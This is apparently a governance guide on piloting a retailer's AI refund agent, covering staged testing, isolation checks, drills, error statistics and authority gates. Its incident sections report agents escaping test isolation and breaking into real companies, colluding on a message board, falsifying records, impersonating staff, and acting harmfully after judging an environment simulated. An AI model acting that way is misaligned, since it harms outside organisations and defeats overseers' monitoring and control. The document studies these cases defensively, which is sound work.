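The retailer now has limits, an owner, an audit trail, reviewers and a way to stop its agent, but most of these exist only on paper. A pilot can test them before thousands of customers depend on them. Many pilots test only whether the agent does the job. Such a pilot counts as a success if the refund agent decides 300 claims correctly, even if nobody has checked who would stop the agent at two in the morning or whether an auditor could explain one of its refusals.

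A pilot that tests governance also shows whether the organisation can control the agent when something goes wrong, so somebody has to cause failures deliberately. This is safe only in an isolated pilot, where tested technical barriers confine the agent's effects.

### Four stages, from old cases to real payments

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
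| Past cases | The agent decides claims that employees closed months ago | Whether it understands the policy, and which kinds of claim it gets wrong | How customers react to it, or how it copes with this month's frauds |
| Copy of the system with artificial data | The agent pays invented customers through a copy of the payment system | What it does with its permissions, and whether limits and alerts work | How real customers write, or whether the live system has the same settings |
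| Shadow running | The agent decides today's claims, but employees still carry out the work | How often it disagrees with employees on current claims | What would have followed from its own questions, emails and payments |
| Small live share with approval | The agent handles 200 claims a day, and an employee approves each decision before it takes effect | How customers respond, and whether reviewers, owner and auditors do their jobs | How it behaves at full volume or without approval |

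The builders should remove the outcome from the record of each past case, or the agent may read that the customer got a refund instead of judging the claim. Clerks also make mistakes, so where the agent and a clerk disagree, an experienced employee should judge the claim without knowing who decided what. IMDA recommends testing an agent's accuracy, adherence to policy and use of tools before deployment, and an agent can pass on one while failing on another. For example, it might pay the right sum but only after demanding a photograph that the policy doesn't require.

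The copy is the best place for dangerous experiments, such as hiding instructions in a photograph. The results apply to the live system only if both systems have the same settings, so the payment team should compare those settings before any real money moves.

Shadow running takes the most staff time. If the agent and the employees disagree on 5 percent of 2,000 claims a day, somebody has to settle 100 claims, which takes ten hours at six minutes each. Employees shouldn't see the agent's decision before making their own, because automation bias would make the two agree more often. Someone should also check a sample of the claims on which they agreed, since both can miss the same forged photograph. The agent reads real customers' data at this stage, so the retailer needs its privacy controls in place even though the agent can't pay anyone.

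In the live stage, the retailer could cut the total limit to 9,000 euros a day, in proportion to the smaller share. It should pick the 200 claims at random, because choosing easy ones would make the error rate look too low. If it hopes to let the agent pay without approval later, it should also count every wrong decision the agent proposes, including those reviewers catch.

### Why somebody has to test the isolation

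A statement in a project plan that the agent can't reach live systems only records what the builders intended. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that agents under test had reached the real internet and broken into another organisation's systems.

These were security tests, unlike an ordinary business pilot. The companies told the agents to break into practice targets and switched off some usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software of its commercial products could make agents over a hundred times less likely to compromise systems they shouldn't touch. That figure is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it makes sense that a refund agent would be much less likely to attack anyone. The management failures, however, could happen in any company.

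#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep the agents off the internet, but they could all use an internal service for installing software, which had its own internet connection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

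OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unapproved message board, and forbidden internet access | The information didn't reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | An alert, which they traced to agents in a security test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
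| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken control of the shared service | Took the service offline and made repairs; security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that someone had attacked it | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert | Began stopping the tests, found the connection and told Hugging Face |

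The staff who investigated the June alert had noticed the agents' message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July didn't know about it. They treated the incident as a damaged service to repair, although others in the company already had evidence that agents were getting around the isolation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. The people on call may not have been careless, since agents in a security test are supposed to act like attackers and an alarm can look like a sign that the test is working.

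OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but it didn't run that software on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

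OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The company is also setting clearer rules on who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it.

Most of what is public about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that it has noted any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

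#### Anthropic, Meta and the tester they shared

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day the company had found three incidents in which its model Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

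In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and believed this to be true. But the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environment, had misunderstood each other. Neither company knew it was open until the review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

Casar, a US congressman, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. His letter dates the earliest incident to April, but there had been another in January. Anthropic found this fourth break-in in August, when it was gathering records for METR and discovered that its first search had missed a set of test runs with internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It has also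 given METR access for an independent investigation.

Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* adds that Irregular told Meta about the incident, and linked it to the fault that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Irregular's environment had therefore failed two customers. Irregular said that no model had escaped from a sealed environment, but this is hardly reassuring because it means the environment had not been sealed.

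Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta with concerns about its safeguards, including how it authorises tests with reduced protections. Directors of any company running a pilot could ask who may switch off a safeguard and who checks that it is back on afterwards.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused the tests and now asks outside testers to take several precautions:

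- Verify the isolation before every test.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for other routes.
- State which systems and actions are in and out of scope. These should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the test as it runs, and end it if the agent goes out of scope.

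The AI Incident Database lists a similar later case, dated 20 October 2026, in which Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task during a safety test. The agents probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated employees to ask for information. They reached the site again during a later, unapproved test. Epoch reported that they did not access confidential information. A company can make such a repeat less likely by automatically cancelling a pilot's approval after any escape and requiring a new signature before the next run.

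### Checking the refund pilot's barriers

At each stage of the refund pilot, and after every change to the systems involved, someone from the security team should sign in with the agent's own identity and try to get out. The builders shouldn't do this themselves, because they will tend to test the barriers they remember building. In the copy of the system, the tester might try to:

- pay one euro to a company account through the live payment system;
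- email an outside address that the retailer controls;
- open an outside website;
- read or change an order in the live database;
- reach live systems through anything the pilot shares with them, such as an email server, a document folder or the software that collects logs.

Every attempt to get past the barriers should fail and trigger an alert that somebody answers. If no alert goes off, an agent could keep testing the barriers for weeks without anyone knowing.

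When isolating a pilot, shared systems are the easiest route out to overlook. OpenAI's agents got out through one, and the coding agent that deleted 48,000 live files had been working in test folders that pointed to the live ones. The retailer can also create a fake customer account that no employee or program has any reason to open, and investigate if anything opens it. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems.

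During shadow running, the tester should be able to read live orders but not change them. In the live stage, the agent has to make real payments, so she checks that it can do nothing beyond its permissions. A day of her time at each stage might cost 500 euros.

Even a careful test covers only the escape routes that somebody thought of. OpenAI says that it had tested its environment and that the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The retailer should therefore limit what an escape would cost. If the pilot pays refunds from a separate bank account with 9,000 euros and no overdraft, it can lose no more than that in payments, even if every other barrier fails.

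### Governance drills and their pass marks

The owner should write down the pass marks before the pilot starts. Otherwise, a team that takes 40 minutes to stop an agent will find reasons to accept that time. The figures in the table are suggestions for the retailer.

| Drill | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Block a forbidden action | Security staff use the agent's identity to attempt a 101-euro refund and a change of bank details | The systems reject both, and the person on duty responds within 15 minutes |
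| Plant errors for reviewers | The queue contains 40 wrong decisions over four weeks | Reviewers catch at least 36 |
| Stop the agent without warning | An auditor raises an alarm at a time that only she knows, including once at night | No payment goes out more than ten minutes after the alarm, and nobody gets paid twice |
| Reconstruct one decision | An auditor picks a refusal from three weeks ago | Within two hours, someone outside the building team can show the evidence, model version, authority and result |
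| Remove the owner for a day | The owner turns off her phone, and reviewers report ten strange refusals | Within an hour, her deputy restricts or stops the agent without using her login |
| Test the vendor's response | The owner reports an invented fault on a Friday evening | Someone able to investigate replies within four hours, and the relevant logs arrive within a day |

To test whether the payment system enforces the refund limit, the tester has to send the command for a 101-euro refund directly to that system. If she asks the agent to make the refund instead, the model may decline, and everyone will conclude that the limit works even though the payment system might have accepted the command. She should run the test in the copy first, then repeat it on the live system with a fake order.

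**Planted errors.** A pass mark of 36 out of 40 planted errors separates good reviewers from mediocre ones reasonably well. A team that catches 95 percent of errors would pass about 95 times in 100, and one that catches 80 percent about eight times in 100. If the retailer uses a second AI model to check the agent's decisions, it should plant errors for that model too. Anthropic ran some of its new monitors on the records of its worst incident, and they would have missed it because the agent's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

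**Reconstruction.** The person reconstructing the decision can't ask the agent or its builders for help, and should compare the agent's records with those of other systems. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Most companies' agents will never falsify records, but an auditor who checks only one set wouldn't notice if they did.

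The owner of a pilot often answers every message within minutes, which hides gaps that will appear once she has other work or is away. For example, her deputy may have the authority to stop the agent but not know it, or may know it but lack the password.

**The vendor.** METR's questions for investigating an AI incident make a good script for this drill. The Decoder reports that they include which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. The retailer should agree with the vendor in advance that it may run such drills, and once the vendor answers, it should immediately reveal that the fault was invented. It should also ask how the vendor would contact it if the vendor found a fault first. Meta learned of its breach that way, but Anthropic couldn't, because its partner didn't know either.

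Another drill, based on the security incidents, tests the agent as well as the staff. Someone submits a claim that the agent can't properly resolve, such as a refund request for an order that doesn't exist. The agent should pass it to an employee and try nothing else. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

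The retailer will probably fail some drills. When it does, it should fix the problem and repeat the drill. It shouldn't average the results, because excellent reviewers don't make up for a broken stop mechanism.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent decides 300 claims in the live stage and gets them all right. Its true error rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. The retailer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1 percent. At full volume, that could still mean 20 wrong refunds a day, costing 800 euros.

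A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent, or two wrong refunds a day, takes about 3,000 clean cases, because three divided by 3,000 is 0.1 percent. At 200 cases a day, this takes 15 days. Even one or two errors make a large difference:

| Errors found | Highest likely rate after 300 cases | Wrong refunds a day at full volume | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Days at 200 a day |
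|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 20 | 3,000 | 15 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 31 | 4,750 | 24 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 42 | 6,300 | 32 |

Reviewing 200 cases a day for 15 days, at two minutes each, costs about 3,000 euros. If the review revealed an error rate of 1 percent and the builders fixed the cause, the retailer would recover the cost within four days of full operation.

The retailer should set the number of cases in advance. If it runs repeated batches of 300 cases and reports only the one without errors, an agent with a 1 percent error rate has a 22 percent chance of producing such a batch within five attempts.

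The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the decisions notices every error. If the checkers catch only 70 percent of planted errors, 300 decisions with no detected errors are compatible with an error rate of about 1.4 percent, or 28 wrong refunds a day.

### Why a clean record can mislead

#### Errors with a shared cause

The arithmetic assumes that errors on different claims are independent, but an agent's errors often have a common cause. Suppose the retailer runs its pilot in June, when only ten of the 300 claims include dark photographs, and the agent gets all ten right. This shows only that its error rate on dark photographs is probably below 26 percent. By December, 400 of the 2,000 daily claims might include dark photographs. An error rate of 25 percent on those would mean 100 wrong decisions a day, five times the maximum the pilot results seemed to imply.

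The retailer should count clean cases separately for each kind of claim that matters, and add cases of rare kinds from past records. It should restart the count when the vendor changes the model or someone rewrites the instructions, because a different agent handled the earlier cases.

#### Hostile customers

Fraudsters learn, so their success rate in a pilot is a poor guide to their success rate later. When an agent handles 200 claims a day and few people know about it, nobody has had much time to find its weaknesses. Once someone finds wording that gets a refund, hundreds of others can copy it within hours, and managers can't measure that risk from 3,000 honest claims.

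The retailer can learn more by offering employees a prize for each new way they find to extract improper refunds from the copy of the system. It could give ten employees one week to try. Even if they all fail, cleverer people may succeed later, so the limits in the payment system still matter more than the result of the contest.

#### Agents that behave differently under test

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently under evaluation, and Anthropic's follow-up to its incidents shows how hard this is to check. The company recreated part of its worst incident as a simulation and tested several models in it. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the real incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed the same kinds of behaviour about 30 percent of the time.

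The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. In a real system, they might have held back, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was also simulated and acted the same way. A test can therefore make an agent look either worse or better than it is. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world.

Anthropic's normal pre-release tests had given no sign of behaviour this serious. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no permitted solution. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic later admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

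The later analysis used a better method, in which researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

A company can run a simple version of this experiment on its own agent. In the copy of the system, the retailer could submit 100 more of the paired claims it uses to test for unfair treatment. One claim in each pair would come from "Test Customer" of 1 Sample Street, and the other from a person with a realistic name, address and order history. If the agent decides the two groups of claims differently, its results on obviously artificial data don't carry over to real customers. The owner should also compare the agent's decisions in shadow running with those in the live stage, and investigate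 any sudden change in how often it refuses similar claims.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's Project Vend is a rare published trial of an agent running a small business. In the first phase, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves.

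Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. For a while it told them to pay into an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, it didn't take the offer. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a vending business.

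In December 2025, the company described a second phase in which it moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and gave it better tools, including records of customers and item costs. It also added an agent to produce merchandise and another to act as chief executive, and the business expanded to New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare.

Anthropic found that procedures helped a great deal, particularly the requirement that Claudius check prices and delivery times before giving a customer a quote. The chief executive agent was less useful. It reduced discounts, but when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, it agreed about eight times as often as it refused. An agent that supervises another may share its weaknesses, especially if both run on similar models, so the retailer shouldn't count a second agent's approval as an independent check.

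Claudius also remained easy to mislead. It was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until somebody pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures.

The trial is limited as evidence about business agents in general. The customers were mostly Anthropic's own employees, who certainly knew more about AI than ordinary shoppers and were probably more hostile, since many enjoyed trying to trick the agent. The models are also out of date. Anthropic changed the model, tools, procedures and number of agents between the phases, with no comparison shop, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The retailer would have the same problem if it replaced the model and rewrote the refund policy between shadow running and the live stage. It should change one thing at a time, or repeat the earlier stage after changing several.

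## Widening, holding or withdrawing authority after the pilot

When the refund pilot ends, the people who built the agent will want it to take over all 2,000 claims a day, and after months of work they will think almost any result is good enough. The retailer can guard against this with a gate, a decision point whose criteria it writes before seeing the results. At the gate, the retailer widens, maintains or reduces the agent's authority.

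### A gate for the refund agent

| Part of the gate | Moving from 200 to 2,000 claims a day |
|---|---|
| Evidence on payments | No more than 5 wrong payments in 3,000, which takes 15 days |
| Evidence on refusals | No more than 10 wrong refusals in 300 |
| Evidence on control | The company has passed every governance drill with this version of the agent |
| Who checks the evidence | Internal audit recounts a sample |
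| Who decides | The owner proposes and the finance reviewer must agree, within two working days; if they disagree, the agent stays at 200 |
| Who may object | Security staff, the data protection officer and any clerk who handles claims; the owner answers each objection in writing before the decision |
| If the agent passes | Two days at 500 claims, two days at 1,000, then 2,000; the total limit rises in proportion, from 9,000 euros a day to 90,000 |
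| If it falls short | It stays at 200 for up to 30 days, then passes or loses authority |

Only the reviewer can block the change, although many people may object to it. The 30-day limit prevents a hold from extending the pilot indefinitely.

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, an agent handling 200 claims a day makes one wrong refund every five days, and one handling 2,000 makes two a day. A pass mark for payments that requires proof of a rate below 0.1 percent would nearly always reject an agent whose true rate is exactly 0.1 percent. The proof takes 3,000 cases without a single error, and such an agent has only a 5 percent chance of producing that run.

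If the gate allows five errors, the same agent passes about 92 times in 100, while one with an error rate of 0.5 percent passes less than once in 100. But this gate gives the retailer weaker assurance, because five errors in 3,000 are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.35 percent, or seven wrong refunds and 280 euros lost a day at full volume. The owner should base the pass mark on the daily loss the company will accept.

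#### What triggers withdrawal

When the agent moves from the pilot to full volume, it makes more errors, and they become harder to spot. Employees check every case during the pilot. If the owner then reads only 20 payments a day and 0.1 percent of payments are wrong, she will find an error about once every 50 days, and the agent will make about 100 errors in that time. Employees should therefore keep checking 200 randomly chosen payments a day for the first four weeks at full volume.

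| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A payment exceeds a limit, or the agent completes a forbidden action | The agent loses all payment rights at once |
| Checks find five or more wrong payments in a week | Back to 200 claims a day |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 36 of 40 planted errors | Back to the last volume at which they passed |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Back to 200 claims a day until the retailer has retested it |

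With 1,400 checks a week, the second trigger would go off by chance about once in 70 weeks if the error rate were 0.1 percent. If the rate rose to 0.5 percent, it would go off in about five weeks out of six.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Automatic rules matter most for the first trigger, since an owner who has just argued for wider authority will be slow to conclude she was wrong. The agent should have to pass the gate again to regain its authority.

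### Widening one thing at a time

The retailer can widen the agent's authority in several ways, and each creates different problems:

| What grows | Example | What could newly go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 2,000 claims a day instead of 200 | Reviewers fall behind, and fraudsters take notice |
| Action types | Sending replacements as well as refunds | A cap in euros doesn't count the kettles leaving the warehouse |
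| Data access | A customer's full purchase history instead of one order | A leak exposes more, and the agent may start treating frequent returners as suspects |
| Autonomy | Paying most claims without approval | Nobody sees a mistake until the money has gone |

If the retailer changed all four of these in the same week and wrong refusals doubled, it wouldn't know which change to reverse and would have to undo them all or guess.

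The retailer should widen the agent's autonomy before increasing its volume. At 2,000 claims a day, approving every decision, as employees do in the pilot, would take 67 hours of work daily. Somebody would soon relax the approvals to clear the queue, so volume and autonomy would change together. If the retailer widens autonomy at 200 claims a day, about 20 payments would wait for approval and employees would check the rest the next day. The 3,000 cases for the gate should come from this period. Even at the highest error rate that would pass the gate, the agent would make only about ten wrong payments, worth 400 euros.

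The official advice is similar but leaves each organisation to set the numbers. The six agencies recommend deploying agents in phases, gradually increasing their access and autonomy, and evaluating them continuously to decide when to expand or roll back. They also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself. IMDA suggests controlling a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach, starting with trained users, approved tools and low-risk internal systems.

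#### GovTech's coding agents

A case study in IMDA's version 1.5 describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) followed this approach with coding agents. After testing for failures and attacks, GovTech introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026. At first, only GovTech employees could use them, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had less access to data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol.

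GovTech used this first phase to prepare for the next. It began setting up central logging and monitoring, tested a way for developers to reach approved tool servers from a sealed environment, and staged attacks on the safeguards.

The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case. GovTech planned to add developers at other government agencies, then outside vendors and contractors. Its own developers would get the new tool connections first, starting with the design software Figma, so that the people with the most experience of the agents would be the first to face any new risks.

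GovTech also found that constant approval requests burdened users. It let them choose a sandbox, a confined part of the computer where an agent may run some commands without asking. This gives the agent more autonomy but access to less of the computer, which addresses reviewer fatigue better than telling reviewers to pay closer attention.

The case study shows a sensible order of expansion but reports no error rates or pass marks, so it doesn't show how GovTech decided it was ready to expand. The retailer also can't copy the first step exactly, because it can't train the customers who send in claims the way GovTech could train its users before giving them an agent.

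### Changes that void earlier evidence

The retailer should also decide beforehand which changes send the agent back for testing after it has passed the gate.

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Error rates, and how well reviewers spot the agent's mistakes | Past cases, then live cases; planted errors |
| New tool | What the agent can reach | Barriers and limits, using the agent's identity; hidden instructions that try to misuse the tool |
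| New customer group, such as a second country | Error rates, because the claims differ | Past cases from that group, paired claims for fairness, shadow running |
| Newly connected agent | Whose mistakes can spread to whom | Both agents together, including when one gives false answers; the handover records; the stop drill |

Some evidence remains valid after each change. A new model calls for new evidence on the agent's judgement, but the payment system will still refuse to pay 101 euros. If the payment system is updated, the security team has to test the limits again, but the evidence on the agent's judgement remains valid.

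Retesting a model can be cheap. Running 3,000 past cases through the new version at 5 cents each costs 150 euros. If the two versions disagree on 2 percent of them, an employee can judge those 60 cases in six hours, for another 180 euros. The retailer should also run the old version twice, because some disagreements come only from the model's randomness. The retailer can't learn from past cases how customers will respond to the new version's questions, so it should still start the new version on a small share of live claims.

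IMDA recommends defining the events that trigger a review, including technical changes, shifts in the business, worsening performance and new regulation. It suggests a lighter process for minor changes such as refining the agent's instructions, a full review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions.

The lighter process for instructions seems too lax, since even tidying the wording can alter the agent's decisions. Any change to the refund agent's instructions should at least be tested on the past cases before it affects a customer.

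The agencies also advise keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to one known to work. With a purchased model, this is possible only while the vendor still offers the old version. The retailer should ask the vendor to keep the old version available alongside the new one for longer than the retailer takes to retest.

Performance can also change even if nobody has modified the agent, because the claims it handles change. An approval should therefore expire, perhaps after a year, unless the owner renews it with recent evidence.

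### Retiring an agent

Withdrawing all of an agent's authority takes more than switching it off, because its keys may still work. If the retailer replaces the refund agent, the owner could retire the old one in this order:

1. Check which other agents and systems rely on it, and tell their owners.
2. Stop giving it new claims, and have employees finish the open ones.
3. Remove its permissions in the payment, order and email systems separately, and cancel its keys.
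4. Try to sign in with its identity, and confirm that every system refuses.
5. Have the vendor delete any customer data it holds, once the retailer has its own copy of the records it must keep.
6. Mark the agent as retired in the register. If someone deletes the entry, an auditor who finds its name in an old payment record won't know what it was.

Pilots also need to be retired. The refund pilot leaves behind a copy of the order system, several test accounts and a bank account holding up to 9,000 euros. These don't get retired because people don't think of them as an agent.

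Retiring an agent by hand depends on someone remembering to do it. The six agencies advise limiting permissions to the time an agent needs them and replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when a job is done. For an agent that works every day, the retailer could make permissions lapse after 90 days unless the owner renews them. A forgotten agent would then lose its access automatically. The owner needs a warning beforehand, or refunds could stop while she is on holiday.

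### Letting authority follow the evidence

A gate changes authority only on a few occasions. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting it continuously with a Bayesian model, which revises its probabilities as evidence arrives. The model estimates which of several hidden conditions the organisation is in, then how much weight to give the AI. In Dixon's tests, these conditions are states of a financial market. For the retailer, they could be "normal" and "organised fraud". The numbers below are invented.

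1. **Predict.** Yesterday the retailer put the probability of organised fraud at 10 percent. It assumes that a normal day has a 5 percent chance of turning into a fraud wave, and that a wave has an 80 percent chance of continuing. Before any new evidence, today's probability is 12.5 percent (0.9 × 0.05 plus 0.1 × 0.8).
2. **Update.** The AI examines today's claims and puts 70 percent on fraud and 30 percent on normal. Bayes' rule multiplies each figure by its prediction, giving 0.0875 for fraud and 0.2625 for normal. Fraud accounts for a quarter of the total, so its probability is now 25 percent.
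3. **Measure the risk.** Dixon multiplies three quantities to get what he calls Belief-at-Risk: H × (1 + D) × C. H is how uncertain the organisation is, from 0 to 1, D is how far its beliefs have moved since last time, and C is the expected loss. If a normal day loses 80 euros and a fraud day 4,000, Belief-at-Risk rises from about 220, assuming beliefs had been steady until yesterday, to about 940.
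4. **Set the authority.** The model chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for the AI's recommendation and gives the rest to a reference recommendation from an independently validated process. It maximises the expected benefit, minus penalties for operational risk, for delegating when Belief-at-Risk is high, for departing from the reference and for the cost of intervening. It also looks ahead, because today's choice affects what the organisation can learn tomorrow.

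A cautious company can raise the penalty on Belief-at-Risk without changing anything else. The weight on the AI's suggestion suits investments because a portfolio can move halfway towards that suggestion. The retailer can't half-approve a refund, so it would have to treat the weight as the share of claims that the agent may decide alone.

The model assumes that an organisation can list the hidden conditions, estimate how likely each is to turn into another, and assign a loss to each. It also assumes that a validated alternative to the AI is always available, which stops being true once the retailer's experienced clerks have left. The evidence in step 2 comes from the AI itself, so if fraudsters have fooled the agent, it will report nothing unusual. Dixon tracks the AI's past reliability separately, which helps, but few customers report being paid too much, so a refund agent's record would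 overstate its reliability.

If the retailer became certain that it faced organised fraud, H would fall to zero and, oddly, so would Belief-at-Risk, however large the expected loss. The retailer would then have to rely on the other penalties to reduce the agent's authority. Dixon says that organisations could substitute another formula, and the retailer would need to do so.

#### How it compares with fixed rules

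Dixon tested the model on simulated markets and on historical market data with stored AI outputs, not on agents working in a company. The next table shows average annual growth over 500 simulations of each kind of AI.

| Simulated AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Dixon's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
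| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Dixon's model avoids most of the damage from a bad AI but also gives up much of the gain from a good one. In a separate comparison with five simpler policies, including a fixed level of delegation and a threshold based on the AI's stated confidence, it scored highest in three of four settings. With persistently poor AI, a simpler rule that quickly returns to the reference process did slightly better. The scoring favoured Dixon's model because it penalises many of the things the model was built to avoid. On investment performance alone, the model only tied with the confidence threshold in average rank.

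A confidence threshold is also a weak baseline for comparison. An agent can be confident and wrong, and in Dixon's model a change in stated confidence rightly has no effect if nothing else has changed. The refund gate relies on cases that employees have checked rather than on the agent's confidence, and any clerk can understand "no more than 5 in 3,000" and see whether the agent passed.

Fixed thresholds waste information. An agent with five errors passes and one with six fails, although the two may be equally good, and a slow decline goes unnoticed until it crosses the threshold. The retailer could reasonably keep the written threshold for increases in authority and use a continuous estimate as an early warning for reductions. If it does, the finance reviewer should approve any change to the penalties. Otherwise the owner could widen the agent's authority by adjusting a number that few of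 her colleagues understand.

### Whether the agent pays for itself

An agent can pass every test of safety and still not be worth running. At full volume, the refund agent saves 200 hours of work a day, worth 6,000 euros. Its daily costs might be as follows:

| Cost | Euros a day |
|---|---|
| Model fees, at 5 cents a refund | 100 |
| Reviewing 200 refunds before payment | 200 |
| The owner's reading | 60 |
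| Checking alerts | 66 |
| Refunds that the limits pass to employees | 90 |
| Wrong refunds, at an error rate of 0.1 percent | 80 |
| An engineer to maintain the agent | 500 |
| Total | 1,096 |

The retailer makes the full profit of almost 5,000 euros a day only if it puts all 200 saved hours to use, by cutting overtime, leaving vacancies unfilled or giving people other useful work. It breaks even at about 37 hours. The gate for full volume should therefore require a named manager who will use the hours and a stated purpose for them.

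Surveys suggest that many companies haven't managed this step. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37 percent of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and tax) to AI, about the same as a year earlier, even though large companies' use of agents had grown considerably. Eighty percent said that AI had made them personally more productive. These results suggest that personal productivity gains often don't increase an organisation's profit, but they don't show that agents are unprofitable, because the profit question covered all AI, including chatbots.

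Productivity gains from AI tools may shrink before they reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers recorded 180 percent more code changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but their total use did not.

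Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it and decide what to release, and the researchers estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for that work. The study is observational and doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, so its percentages don't carry over to refunds, though human review probably causes similar delays there. If the agent decides a claim in a minute but the payment then waits three days for an employee's approval, the customer will hardly notice the faster decision.

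#### The 95 percent and the 40 percent

Executives who doubt an agent's value often quote the claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail. It comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which states that 95 percent of organisations get no return from generative AI. Fortune (2025) spread a different version, reporting that about 5 percent of pilots achieve rapid revenue growth while most have little or no measurable effect on profit. It said the findings were based on 150 interviews, a survey of 350 employees and an analysis of 300 public deployments. The 95 percent figure is unreliable because it is used both for organisations with no return and for pilots without rapid revenue growth, which are different things.

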